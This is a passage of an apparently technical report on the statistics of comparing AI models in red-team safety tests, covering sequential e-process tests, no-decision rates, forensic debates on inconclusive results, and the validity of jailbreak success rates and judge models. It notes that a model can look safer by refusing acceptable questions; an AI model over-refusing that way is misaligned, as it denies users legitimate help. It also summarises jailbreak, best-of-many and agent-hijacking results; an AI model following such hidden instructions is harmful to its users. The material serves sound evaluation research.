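| 1 | A | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | B | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 4 | A | 1.38 | 0.61 |
| 5 | A | 1.66 | 0.49 |

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a bettor gets rich by luck. If the claim is true, then

$$P\left(W_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

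If a bettor who planned to quit on reaching 40 got there in more than 1 in 40 games, their average final wealth would be above the starting 1, because wealth is never negative. That is impossible in a game with no expected gain. The 1-in-40 limit applies to reaching 40 at any point in the game, so the evaluator can check the results after each prompt and stop or continue for any reason.

The evaluator declares A worse if the first bettor reaches 40 and B worse if the second does. Until then, the result is no decision. With this threshold, the chance of a false winner is at most 2.5% in each direction and 5% in total. An evaluator who accepts Jones and Tukey's argument that exact equality is impossible can use a threshold of 20 instead.

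After all 49 pairs in the red-team example, the bettor on A has 1.2³¹ × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 5.1 and the bettor on B has about 0.03, both far below 40. No constant stake would have reached 40, since the best one in hindsight, about 27%, ends at 5.7. With 49 discordant pairs, the fixed exact test needs a split of at least 32 to 17 for a verdict, while the 20% bettor needs at least 37 to 12.

The stake matters more when the models are close. A stake of 20% is ideal if the true split is 60:40. At 55:45 it is too large, so gains and losses roughly cancel out, and the bettor may never reach 40 however long the test runs. Kotawala avoids choosing a single stake by dividing the starting wealth equally among 98 bettors, each with a different guess about the split, from 1% to 99% excluding 50%. This protects against a bad guess but wastes the money given to bettors with poor guesses. On the red team's data, the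 combined wealth would end at about 1.0, where it started.

### Why the test never closes by itself

If the models are equally safe, both bettors gradually lose their money. After 200 evenly split pairs, each has about 0.017 left. But the evaluator can't conclude from these losses, however large, that the models are equal, because a bettor who stakes too much also loses when there is a real difference. Without an additional rule, the test continues.

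The easiest addition is a cap on the number of comparisons, as with the SPRT. But with anytime-valid evidence, the evaluator can later raise the cap and continue from the same wealth, which isn't allowed after a fixed test or a finished group-sequential test.

A futility rule stops the comparison earlier, once a verdict is impossible or very unlikely. Suppose the cap is 270 discordant pairs and a bettor has a wealth of 1 with 20 pairs to go. Winning every remaining bet would bring it only to 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which is below the threshold of 40. For group-sequential designs, Lewis (2023), in *An introduction to group sequential methods*, distinguishes binding futility rules, where the error calculation assumes that the investigator will stop, from non-binding ones, which the calculation ignores. Continuing past a binding rule raises the error rate. For an e-process, every futility rule is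 non-binding, because the threshold doesn't depend on stopping for futility.

Neither rule can show that the models are practically equivalent. For that, the evaluator needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. The evaluator can build one by running a separate bettor against every possible value and keeping the values whose bettors haven't yet reached 20. Ordinary intervals don't have this property. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) points out that methods that keep updating an interval until it is narrow enough may not reach their claimed coverage.

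If we treat the rate of disagreement as known, a mixture of bettors like Kotawala's gives a confidence sequence for the red team's data that currently runs from about −1.7 to 6.3 points. The fixed interval ran from −0.1 to 5.3. The sequence is nearly 50% wider, and narrowing it to the fixed interval's width would take about twice as much data.

Once the whole interval lies inside the margin, the evaluator can declare practical equivalence. With a 2-point margin, this takes two bettors, one against each limit. The bettor against "A is worse by 2 points or more" multiplies their wealth by 5/4 when only B fails and by 5/6 when only A fails. At a 60:40 split, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 5/4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1, so the bet is fair. When both bettors' wealth has reached 20, the evaluator can reject both limits with an error rate of at most 5%. For equally safe models, this takes roughly 230 discordant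 pairs on average, or 2,300 prompts, compared with 2,100 for a fixed test that has an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The comparison still needs a cap on the number of prompts, because a true difference right at the margin may never be settled.

### Has the model changed by more than a tolerance?

A developer or regulator may want to know whether a model still behaves like the version that passed its safety tests. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) built an e-process for this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Both versions answer the same prompts, and an automatic classifier scores each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores each version tends to get, then bets on the next batch. The auditor reports a change once the wealth reaches 20.

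To allow for harmless variation, the test divides the wealth by e^ε after each prompt, where ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0.0038, each division reduces the wealth by less than 0.4%, but 1,000 prompts reduce it by a factor of about 45, so the wealth grows overall only if the bets have a steady advantage.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With no tolerance, the audit detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for more distant versions.

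They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. Average toxicity rose in all five models, and one became more toxic than a version trained specifically to refuse less. With the tolerance set to the distance that a change in sampling settings produces (0.0038), the test detected all five in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. It detected a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance from the original.

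The evidence on false alarms is thinner. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised an alarm in one of 24 runs (4.2%) for Llama 3 and in none for the other two models. Repeating an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each batch raised an alarm in two of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of the models and in none for the third. These counts are small, so Ville's inequality is a much better reason to trust the audit than this experiment.

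When used to compare two models, the audit detects a change in the distribution of scores but does not establish which version is safer, so a verdict needs a separate bettor for each direction. The tolerance is also hard to interpret because it is a distance that the neural network defines. For two of the toxic versions, the estimated distance was still rising after the researchers had used every prompt in the dataset. A margin stated as the number of extra toxic answers per thousand would be easier to defend to a regulator.

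The audit can return only "changed" or no decision. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23. All ten runs, of up to 600 prompts each, ended with no decision.

### What does it cost?

The table compares how many discordant pairs three designs need when the true split is 60:40. Each design has about 80% power and at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the models are equal. The figures are rough calculations.

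| Design | Maximum number of pairs | Average number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 190 | 190 |
| Pocock, five looks | 240 | 150 |
| E-process with 20% stake, look after every pair | 270 | 160 |

If the evaluator guesses the size of the difference correctly, the e-process needs only slightly more prompts than Pocock's design. It needs more when the size is unknown. In Kotawala's simulations of two real model pairs, the mixture of 98 bettors used on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many prompts as a fixed test with 80% power, though it reached a verdict in at least 97% of runs.

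Kotawala also applied the stricter standard to two public leaderboards. The number of unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14 out of 40 on one and from 4 to 5 out of 9 on the other, MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The newly unresolved pair on MMLU-Pro is Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz. Reflection alone was right on 1,680 questions and Arcee alone on 1,454, which gives a fixed-test p-value of 0.006%. Kotawala writes that these data do not cross the anytime-valid threshold, but the paper's own formula gives a final wealth of about 79, well above its threshold of 20, so an evaluator running the e-process would have reached a decision. The pair instead falls short of the paper's sample-size target, which also requires 80% power.

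By contrast, Gao's much smaller study, *Deadline-Valid Replay*, reached no verdict. It compared ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5 models under a time limit, such as answering at once or sampling several answers first. The apparent leader varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached the wealth of 20 needed for a verdict. The highest was 3.675, from only three discordant prompts out of 120. Staking everything each time could at most have doubled the wealth three times, to 8, so this comparison could not have produced a verdict. Correcting for all the comparisons in the study would raise the threshold to 1,440, which takes at least 11 discordant prompts to reach. Such corrections matter most for leaderboards, where *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* applies e-processes to many models at once.

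## How often do comparisons end with no decision, and what lowers that rate?

An evaluator can estimate the no-decision rate before running any tests. The earlier formula gives the probability of no decision for one fixed true gap. A developer or leaderboard operator compares many pairs of models with different true gaps, so the expected no-decision rate is the average of that probability over those gaps.

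### Averaging over the true gaps

Suppose the true gaps between pairs of models follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ of 2 points. Each comparison uses the red-team design with 500 shared prompts and a standard error of 1.4 points. A measured gap is the true gap plus sampling error, and the two variances add, so the measured gaps have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.4²), or about 2.44 points. A two-sided 5% test gives no decision when the measured gap is below 1.96 × 1.4 ≈ 2.74 points. That is 1.12 standard deviations, and 74% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. In general,

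$$P(\text{no decision}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \tau^2/\mathrm{SE}^2}}\right) - 1,$$

where c is the test's threshold, here 1.96.

With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves and the no-decision rate falls to about 48%. Each further quadrupling cuts that rate roughly in half. Reaching 25% takes about 9,000 prompts per comparison, and reaching 10% takes about 59,000.

The spread of the true gaps, τ, matters as much as the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, the no-decision rate is 89% if τ is 1 point and 48% if τ is 4 points. An evaluator can estimate τ from past comparisons by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured gaps and taking the square root. If earlier tests of the same size produced gaps with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, then τ is √(2.44² − 1.4²), or 2 points. The estimate is rough with only a few past comparisons.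 An estimate from rival developers' models also shouldn't be used for successive versions of one model, which probably differ less.

Many of the undecided pairs are far from equal. In the example, about 19% of the pairs that end with no decision have a true gap above 2 points, compared with about 32% of all pairs.

### What each change buys

The table shows what happens when the evaluator changes one feature of the 500-prompt design. All the figures assume the same pairs of models.

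| Design | No decision | Wrong direction, share of all comparisons | Wrong direction, share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 shared prompts, 5% level | 74% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 2,000 shared prompts | 48% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% level | 65% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 20% level | 54% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Separate prompts, 500 per model | 81% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Harder prompts, twice the disagreement | 62% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

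Allowing a higher error rate requires no extra prompts, but the added verdicts are wrong more often than the existing ones. In 1,000 comparisons, moving from the 5% to the 10% level (Jones and Tukey's rule at 5%) adds about 85 verdicts, of which 6, or one in 14, name the wrong model. Moving to the 20% level adds another 117, of which about one in nine is wrong. Even then, only about 5% of all verdicts are wrong, because large gaps are fairly common in this example. An evaluator who is confident of the spread of true gaps could reasonably use a looser level than 5%. If the true gaps were mostly tiny, the same choice would produce far more wrong verdicts.

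When both models can answer the same prompts, pairing is the improvement that takes the least work. Without it, the red team would need about 830 prompts per model to return to 74%.

Harder prompts lower the no-decision rate because they produce more discordant pairs. Suppose half of the 500 prompts never work against any model, and the red team replaces them with prompts as effective as the other half. The models then disagree twice as often and the true gaps double, while the standard error grows only from 1.4 to about 2 points. This lowers the no-decision rate as much as running 1,000 of the original prompts would.

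However, the results now describe a different set of attacks. A 4-point gap on the new set corresponds to 2 points on the old one, so the margin has to change too. The red team should also choose the harder prompts by testing them on older models. If it kept the prompts on which A and B had already disagreed and counted those answers again, it would be using the same evidence twice. If the prompts are so hard that both models fail on all of them, there are no discordant pairs.

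A margin can push the rate in either direction, as the next table shows for the three-sided test.

| Margin | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 8,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (test against zero) | 74% | 48% | 26% |
| 1 point | 87% | 74% | 43% |
| 2 points | 95% | 58% | 30% |
| 3 points | 76% | 34% | 16% |

With 500 prompts, a 2-point margin is close to the worst choice for reaching a decision, because few differences clearly exceed it and the test is too small to establish equivalence. A 3-point margin makes it possible to establish equivalence, but a difference of almost 3 points may be too harmful to ignore.

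When the test is inconclusive, the evaluator can often still make a weaker claim. With the same 500 prompts and 2-point margin, the evaluator can call the leading model non-inferior whenever it leads by at least 0.3 points, which happens in about 90% of comparisons. That may be enough for a buyer who only needs to avoid a much worse model.

### ParEvalLayer

Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, treat the no-decision rate as a target that a design has to meet. Their software reads the results of an unfinished benchmark run in which two AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then applies a policy that the evaluator has fixed in advance and returns one of four actions:

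| Action | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Promote | The tested agent is better than the other by more than the margin |
| Reject | It is not better by more than the margin |
| Continue | More tasks are needed, and the budget allows them |
| Abstain | The budget has run out without enough evidence |

A "reject" result does not necessarily mean that the other agent is better. With a 5-point margin, the software could reject an agent that is 3 points better than the other.

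Benchmarks divide their tasks into groups, such as by the code repository a bug comes from, and the software first checks that the run covers enough tasks from each group. If 100 tasks fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20 and the budget is 20 tasks, the run needs 10, 6 and 4. If coverage is adequate, the software uses a bootstrap, drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the observed differences between the agents and averaging each sample. At the end of the budget, it promotes the tested agent if its measured lead exceeds the margin and at least 95% of the resampled averages do too. It rejects the agent if the same test succeeds in reverse, and otherwise it abstains.

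A budget counts as sufficient if it meets four targets. At most 5% of the agents that deserve rejection may be promoted, and at most 5% of those that deserve promotion may be rejected. At most 5% of cases may reach a decision without adequate coverage, and at most 25% may end with no decision. Huang and Shen added the 25% limit so that a rule couldn't succeed by deciding only the easy comparisons.

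To find sufficient budgets, they replayed finished public benchmarks as if each run had stopped early. They used the complete record to determine the right answer for each pair of agents. For most benchmarks, they shuffled the tasks into 500 orders per comparison, then tried budgets from 5% to 95% of the tasks in steps of 5 percentage points. They counted each pair twice, once with each agent as the one under test.

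| Benchmark | Type of task | Comparisons | Sufficient budget, no margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Using apps | 306 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Controlling a desktop | 56 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| tau-bench | Conversations with tool use | 12 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 156 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | 552 | none | 55% | 35% |

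The obstacle was usually too many undecided comparisons, and rarely wrong decisions. With 25% of the tasks and no margin, both versions of SWE-bench met the error and coverage targets, but 55.92% of comparisons on Lite and 93.64% on Verified were undecided. Even with 95% of the tasks, 27.25% of comparisons on Lite were undecided, just over the limit for undecided comparisons.

Close scores explain the undecided share on Lite fairly well. The formula for a spread of true gaps, fitted to the undecided share at the 95% budget, predicts about 48% undecided at 25% of the tasks, close to the actual 56%. For Verified, the same calculation from the 90% budget predicts about 42%, less than half the actual figure. In the complete record, 54 of the 78 pairs on Verified differ by more than 10 points, and neither a wider margin nor a looser cutoff made early stopping possible there. The coverage rule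 is a more likely cause of Verified's undecided comparisons than close scores. If so, a better order of tasks would lower the no-decision rate more than a different significance test would.

Dropping the coverage rule can lead to good agents being rejected. On tau-bench, Huang and Shen ran the cheapest tasks first and forced a decision at 25% of the tasks. This cost only 11.51% of the usual amount, but it never achieved adequate coverage. With a 5-point margin, it rejected four of the five agents that deserved promotion.

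As expected, raising the cutoff lowered the sufficient budget on AppWorld, from 25% of the tasks at a 2% cutoff to 15% at a 5% cutoff and 10% at a 10% cutoff. Measuring the budget in time instead of tasks didn't help on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. About 36% of comparisons there were still undecided at 95% of the elapsed time.

The replay checks only whether an early decision agrees with the finished record, which is itself a sample of possible tasks and includes the tasks already seen. After 285 of 300 tasks, the last 15 can hardly reverse a large lead. The bootstrap doesn't account for this because it treats the tasks as a sample from a much larger population. It is therefore conservative about the finished record, and in one set of checks its error rate never exceeded 1.40%, against a target of 5%. These checks don't show that the decisions would be as reliable on new tasks.

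Huang and Shen also state that the replay gives no guarantee for stopping a live run. Their rule makes one decision at a fixed budget, so an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly needs a sequential test. They averaged repeated runs of the same agent, which hides some of the variation a live test would have. The tau-bench result comes from only 12 comparisons among a few agents, and the 95% interval for the share of undecided comparisons is 7% to 44%.

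### How counting can mislead

Leaving undecided comparisons out of the accuracy figure can make almost any rule look good. In the 500-prompt example, about 99.9% of verdicts are correct at a significance level of 0.1%. But the test gives a verdict in only 6% of comparisons, nearly all of them between models that differ greatly in quality.

Keeping undecided comparisons in the denominator, as Huang and Shen do, creates the opposite problem, because every abstention lowers the error rate. With 25% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, only about 6% of their comparisons reached a decision, so even if three-quarters of those decisions had been wrong, the overall error rate would still have been about 5%. Their separate limit on abstentions prevents a rule that decides so rarely from passing.

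Forensic scientists have argued about the same choice for years. A firearms examiner compares marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. In accuracy studies, where researchers know the right answer, the false positive rate (the share of different-gun pairs that examiners wrongly attribute to one gun) depends heavily on how the researchers treat inconclusive results.

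*Continued confusion about inconclusives and error rates* (Scurich and Dror, 2020) illustrates this with a study of cartridge cases by Baldwin and colleagues. That study kept inconclusive results in the denominator and reported a false positive rate of 1.0%. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology excluded them and got 1.5%. Counting them as errors gives a rate of 35%.

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) found an even wider range in a newer study of bullets. The table also includes the 500-prompt example for comparison.

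| Treatment of undecided cases | Cartridge cases | Bullets | 500-prompt model comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Left out | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Counted as half an error | 18% | 29.8% | 37% |
| Counted as errors | 35% | 58% | 74% |

The bullet figures are for examiners who made at least one elimination based on fine individual marks. Other examiners never did, and some laboratories forbid such eliminations unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model. For examiners who never made such an elimination, the false positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusive results count as correct and 100% if they are left out, because their only conclusive answers for different-gun pairs were wrong identifications.

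Leaving inconclusive results out of the calculation raises error rates more when examiners abstain more often. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to a handwriting study that included them, but leaving them out only raised its false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that their study doesn't treat inconclusive results as correct, since it doesn't count them as true positives or true negatives either.

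### Can "inconclusive" be a mistake?

Scurich and Dror argue that answering "inconclusive" can be an error. If most examiners justifiably identify a pair as coming from one gun, an examiner who calls the same pair inconclusive has made a mistake. But a cartridge case that has been run over on a motorway and left in a sewer may contain no usable information, in which case "inconclusive" is the only right answer. They propose that studies include such items and have independent experts decide beforehand which ones are inconclusive.

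Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives'*, objects that this adds a third possible truth when there are only two. Either one gun fired both bullets or it didn't. An examiner who reports an inconclusive result has declined to say which, so there is no statement to mark as true or false.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, agree that an inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect, but they show that error rates alone can't describe a method that allows such results. A method that always answers "inconclusive" has an error rate of 0%, the same as one that is always right. Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of results, with a row for each true state and a column for each possible answer. Any single error rate leaves out part of that table, including whether abstentions are more common for one true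 state than the other. In the bullet study, examiners reached no conclusion on 66% of different-gun pairs and 22% of same-gun pairs, so abstentions were evidence of different guns.

Swofford and colleagues also separate two questions that Scurich and Dror combine. The first is how well a method performs, which depends on how well its answers distinguish the true states. The second is whether an examiner followed the method. An inconclusive result can be inappropriate in this second sense if the method's criteria called for a conclusion.

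This distinction works better for comparing models than for comparing bullets, because a statistical test has an explicit threshold. If the data cross it and the evaluator still reports no decision, perhaps because the developer's model lost, anyone with the counts can show that the evaluator broke the rule. Scurich and Dror's concern remains, because a developer can follow the rule exactly and still avoid unfavourable verdicts by running a test too small to reach any.

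Luby and Kadane try to measure how far abstentions depend on the examiner and how far on the item. They depend entirely on the examiner if two examiners out of eight always abstain and the others never do, and entirely on the item if everyone abstains on the same item and on no others. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane divide the variation in abstention rate between examiners by the total variation between examiners and between items. For different-source pairs, they attribute 74% of the inconclusive results to the examiners in the bullet study (again counting only those who made eliminations), but only 15.5% in a study of fingerprints. Biedermann welcomes the attention to patterns but doubts that a share of the abstentions can be potential errors if no individual abstention is.

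An evaluator could check whether the undecided results cluster in certain pairs of models or in certain tests. If one test returns no decision for nearly every pair while other tests separate the same models, that test is probably too small or too easy.

### The figures to report

Outside a replay or a simulation, nobody knows the true gaps between models, so an evaluator can't publish the full table that Swofford and colleagues recommend. The evaluator can instead report the counts of each outcome and the error rates expected under stated assumptions. The table shows both for a hypothetical developer that has run 40 comparisons with the 500-prompt design.

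| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule fixed in advance | Two-sided test at 5%, no margin, 500 shared prompts |
| Comparisons run, including unpublished ones | 40 |
| Verdicts | 12, each naming a better model |
| Verdicts the design could not reach | Practical equivalence |
| Observed no-decision rate | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Planned no-decision rate | 74%, if true gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points |
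| Reasons for no decision | 26 gaps too small for the test, 2 with incomplete coverage |
| Expected wrong directions | 0.5% of all comparisons, 1.9% of verdicts, under the same assumption |

Readers can check the results against the planned rate. If the 40 comparisons are independent, anywhere from about 24 to 35 undecided results fits the plan. If only 15 were undecided, either the models differ more than the developer assumed or the developer didn't follow the stated rule. If the developer left out the 28 undecided comparisons, readers would see only 12 clear wins and couldn't make this check.

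Each undecided comparison should also be reported with its confidence interval. Intervals of −0.1 to 5.3 points and −2.7 to 2.7 points both include zero, so neither comparison reaches a decision at the 5% level, but a buyer worried about a 4-point difference can rule it out only in the second case.

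## When should a red-team comparison withhold a verdict?

A red-team comparison may not support a verdict because the test is too imprecise, as in the 500-prompt example, or because it isn't valid, meaning that the attack success rates don't measure what the evaluator wants to compare. Adding prompts improves only precision. If the test isn't valid, more prompts narrow the interval around the wrong number, so the evaluator should withhold the verdict even if the difference is highly significant.

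### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. Which probability it estimates depends on a threat model with three parts: a criterion for which responses count as harmful, a distribution of the goals attackers might have, and the conditions they work under, such as their knowledge and budget. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal.

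Two rates are comparable if the comparison has both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the measured rates estimate those probabilities accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one lacks conceptual coherence, however many patients take part. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), gave general advice against comparing attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more useful because it states when a comparison is sound.

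The test prompts can break the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published benchmark and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model can look safer on prompts like these by refusing acceptable questions.

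### One attempt or the best of many

One published study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method had 392 responses per request to produce a success, while the second had only one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

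They then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 prompts. For each prompt, they drew 49 responses under each of 49 sampling settings, which control how random the responses are. The one-shot rate, the share of single responses that the judge marked as harmful, stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate, the share of prompts with at least one harmful response, rose as the settings became more random. The average chance of a harmful response barely changed, but harmful responses went from being frequent on a few prompts to occasional on many.

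This spread can reverse the order of two models, as in a hypothetical case.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | One-shot rate | Best-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% on one prompt in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |
| B | 2% on every prompt | 2% | 64% |

Model B is safer if the service blocks an attacker after one attempt, but Model A is much safer if attackers can keep trying. An evaluator who hasn't decided which kind of attacker matters can't name a winner, even with a larger sample.

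Allowing many attempts per prompt can also hide the differences between attack methods. On a benchmark of 160 prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt to Llama 2 7B 50 times, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

The effect also appears in tests of agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in a file or message divert an AI agent from its task. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried attacks on five tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which draws on a competition with 22 models, success rates approached 100% for most models within ten queries. When success rates are that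 high, the test can't distinguish the models, even if one of them takes far more effort to break.

### When the judge makes more mistakes on one model

Most evaluators let software decide whether an attack succeeded, usually a trained classifier or another language model. If the true failure rate is α, the judge catches a share t of failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, the measured rate is on average

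$$p = t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha).$$

Suppose models A and B both truly fail on 5% of prompts and the judge catches 90% of failures for each. It wrongly flags 2% of A's safe answers but 5% of B's, perhaps because B discusses a dangerous topic at length before refusing. The measured rates are

$$p_A = 0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 6.4\%, \qquad p_B = 0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.25\%.$$

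The 2.85-point gap comes entirely from the judge. The table shows how a larger test would affect this gap, assuming the two models' results are independent.

| Prompts per model | Typical 95% interval for the gap (points) | Chance of a verdict against B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 1.2 to 4.5 | 92% |
| 8,000 | 2.0 to 3.7 | nearly 100% |

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still measure different failure rates when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers, yet the average measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the models' ranking. A rule-based judge gave the same attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64%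 and 36%.

Judges used in safety tests are often inaccurate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of harmful answers, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified answers and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Judges' errors also vary with the model under test, which matters more for comparing models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge agreed with humans especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

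Evaluators sometimes argue that a known bias strengthens their conclusion. When humans checked 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for models that process audio, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper infers that its measured safety improvement is, if anything, too small. That follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence. If the defence also changes how the model words its safe answers, the measured improvement could be too large.

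Judge error is much less likely to explain a very large gap. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. If the models were equally safe, the judge's error rates would have to differ between them by an average of 86 percentage points to produce that gap.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

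If experts label a sample of each model's answers, the evaluator can estimate t and f and solve the earlier equation for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat t - \hat f}.$$

In the example, it gives (6.4 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 5% for A and (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 5% for B, so the false gap disappears.

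The interval has to widen because t and f are now estimates too. With n test prompts, m₁ labelled failures and m₀ labelled safe answers, the approximate squared standard error for one model is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right].$$

Suppose the red team runs 2,000 prompts per model, and experts have labeled 100 failures and 400 safe answers from each model's earlier tests. The corrected interval for the gap runs from −3.4 to 3.4 points, about twice as wide as the uncorrected one. The comparison therefore returns no decision instead of a false verdict against B.

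Even with unlimited test prompts, the interval would extend about 2.9 points to each side, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. Labeling more of B's safe answers would be the best use of further effort, because they account for nearly half of the total variance.

The evaluator also has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model. Pooling the two models' labels would give a false-alarm rate of 3.5% for both and "corrected" failure rates of 3.4% for A and 6.6% for B. The false gap would grow from 2.85 points to 3.3.

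*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It compared the accuracy of two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on benchmark questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in points, estimated with the help of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
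| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to make that estimate more precise. It returned no decision in mathematics, where the models were almost equal. In biology it got the direction of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value. The biology judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, and no formula can fully correct for that. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates for each model and to weaken their claims when those rates differ or the judge is poor.

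### A reply on what red-team tests can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the criticism from Chouldechova and colleagues. Kaur disagrees, however, with people who conclude from such work that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, which Chouldechova and colleagues don't claim. Kaur calculates how far a result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Getting no failures from 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, so very rare failures need other methods.

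Kaur also shows that a powerful attack isn't necessarily informative. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model favours "safe" by a factor of 9. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, the factor is 1.5. The same applies when a red team compares two models, since attacks that beat both produce no discordant pairs.

The reply is convincing about precision, but it doesn't remove the validity problem. Kaur's theorems assume a scoring rule and describe one model's failure rate under it. In the worked example, a larger test would measure 6.4% and 9.25% very precisely, but the comparison between them would still be wrong.

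### Attempts that are not independent

Kaur's calculations, like most in earlier sections, assume that attempts are roughly independent, but red-team attempts usually come in clusters. One attacker may submit 100 variations of one idea, or a team may test the same harmful behaviour many times. If one attempt in a cluster succeeds, the others are more likely to succeed too, so each adds less information than an independent attempt would.

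The design effect measures the loss. For clusters of m attempts each,

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}},$$

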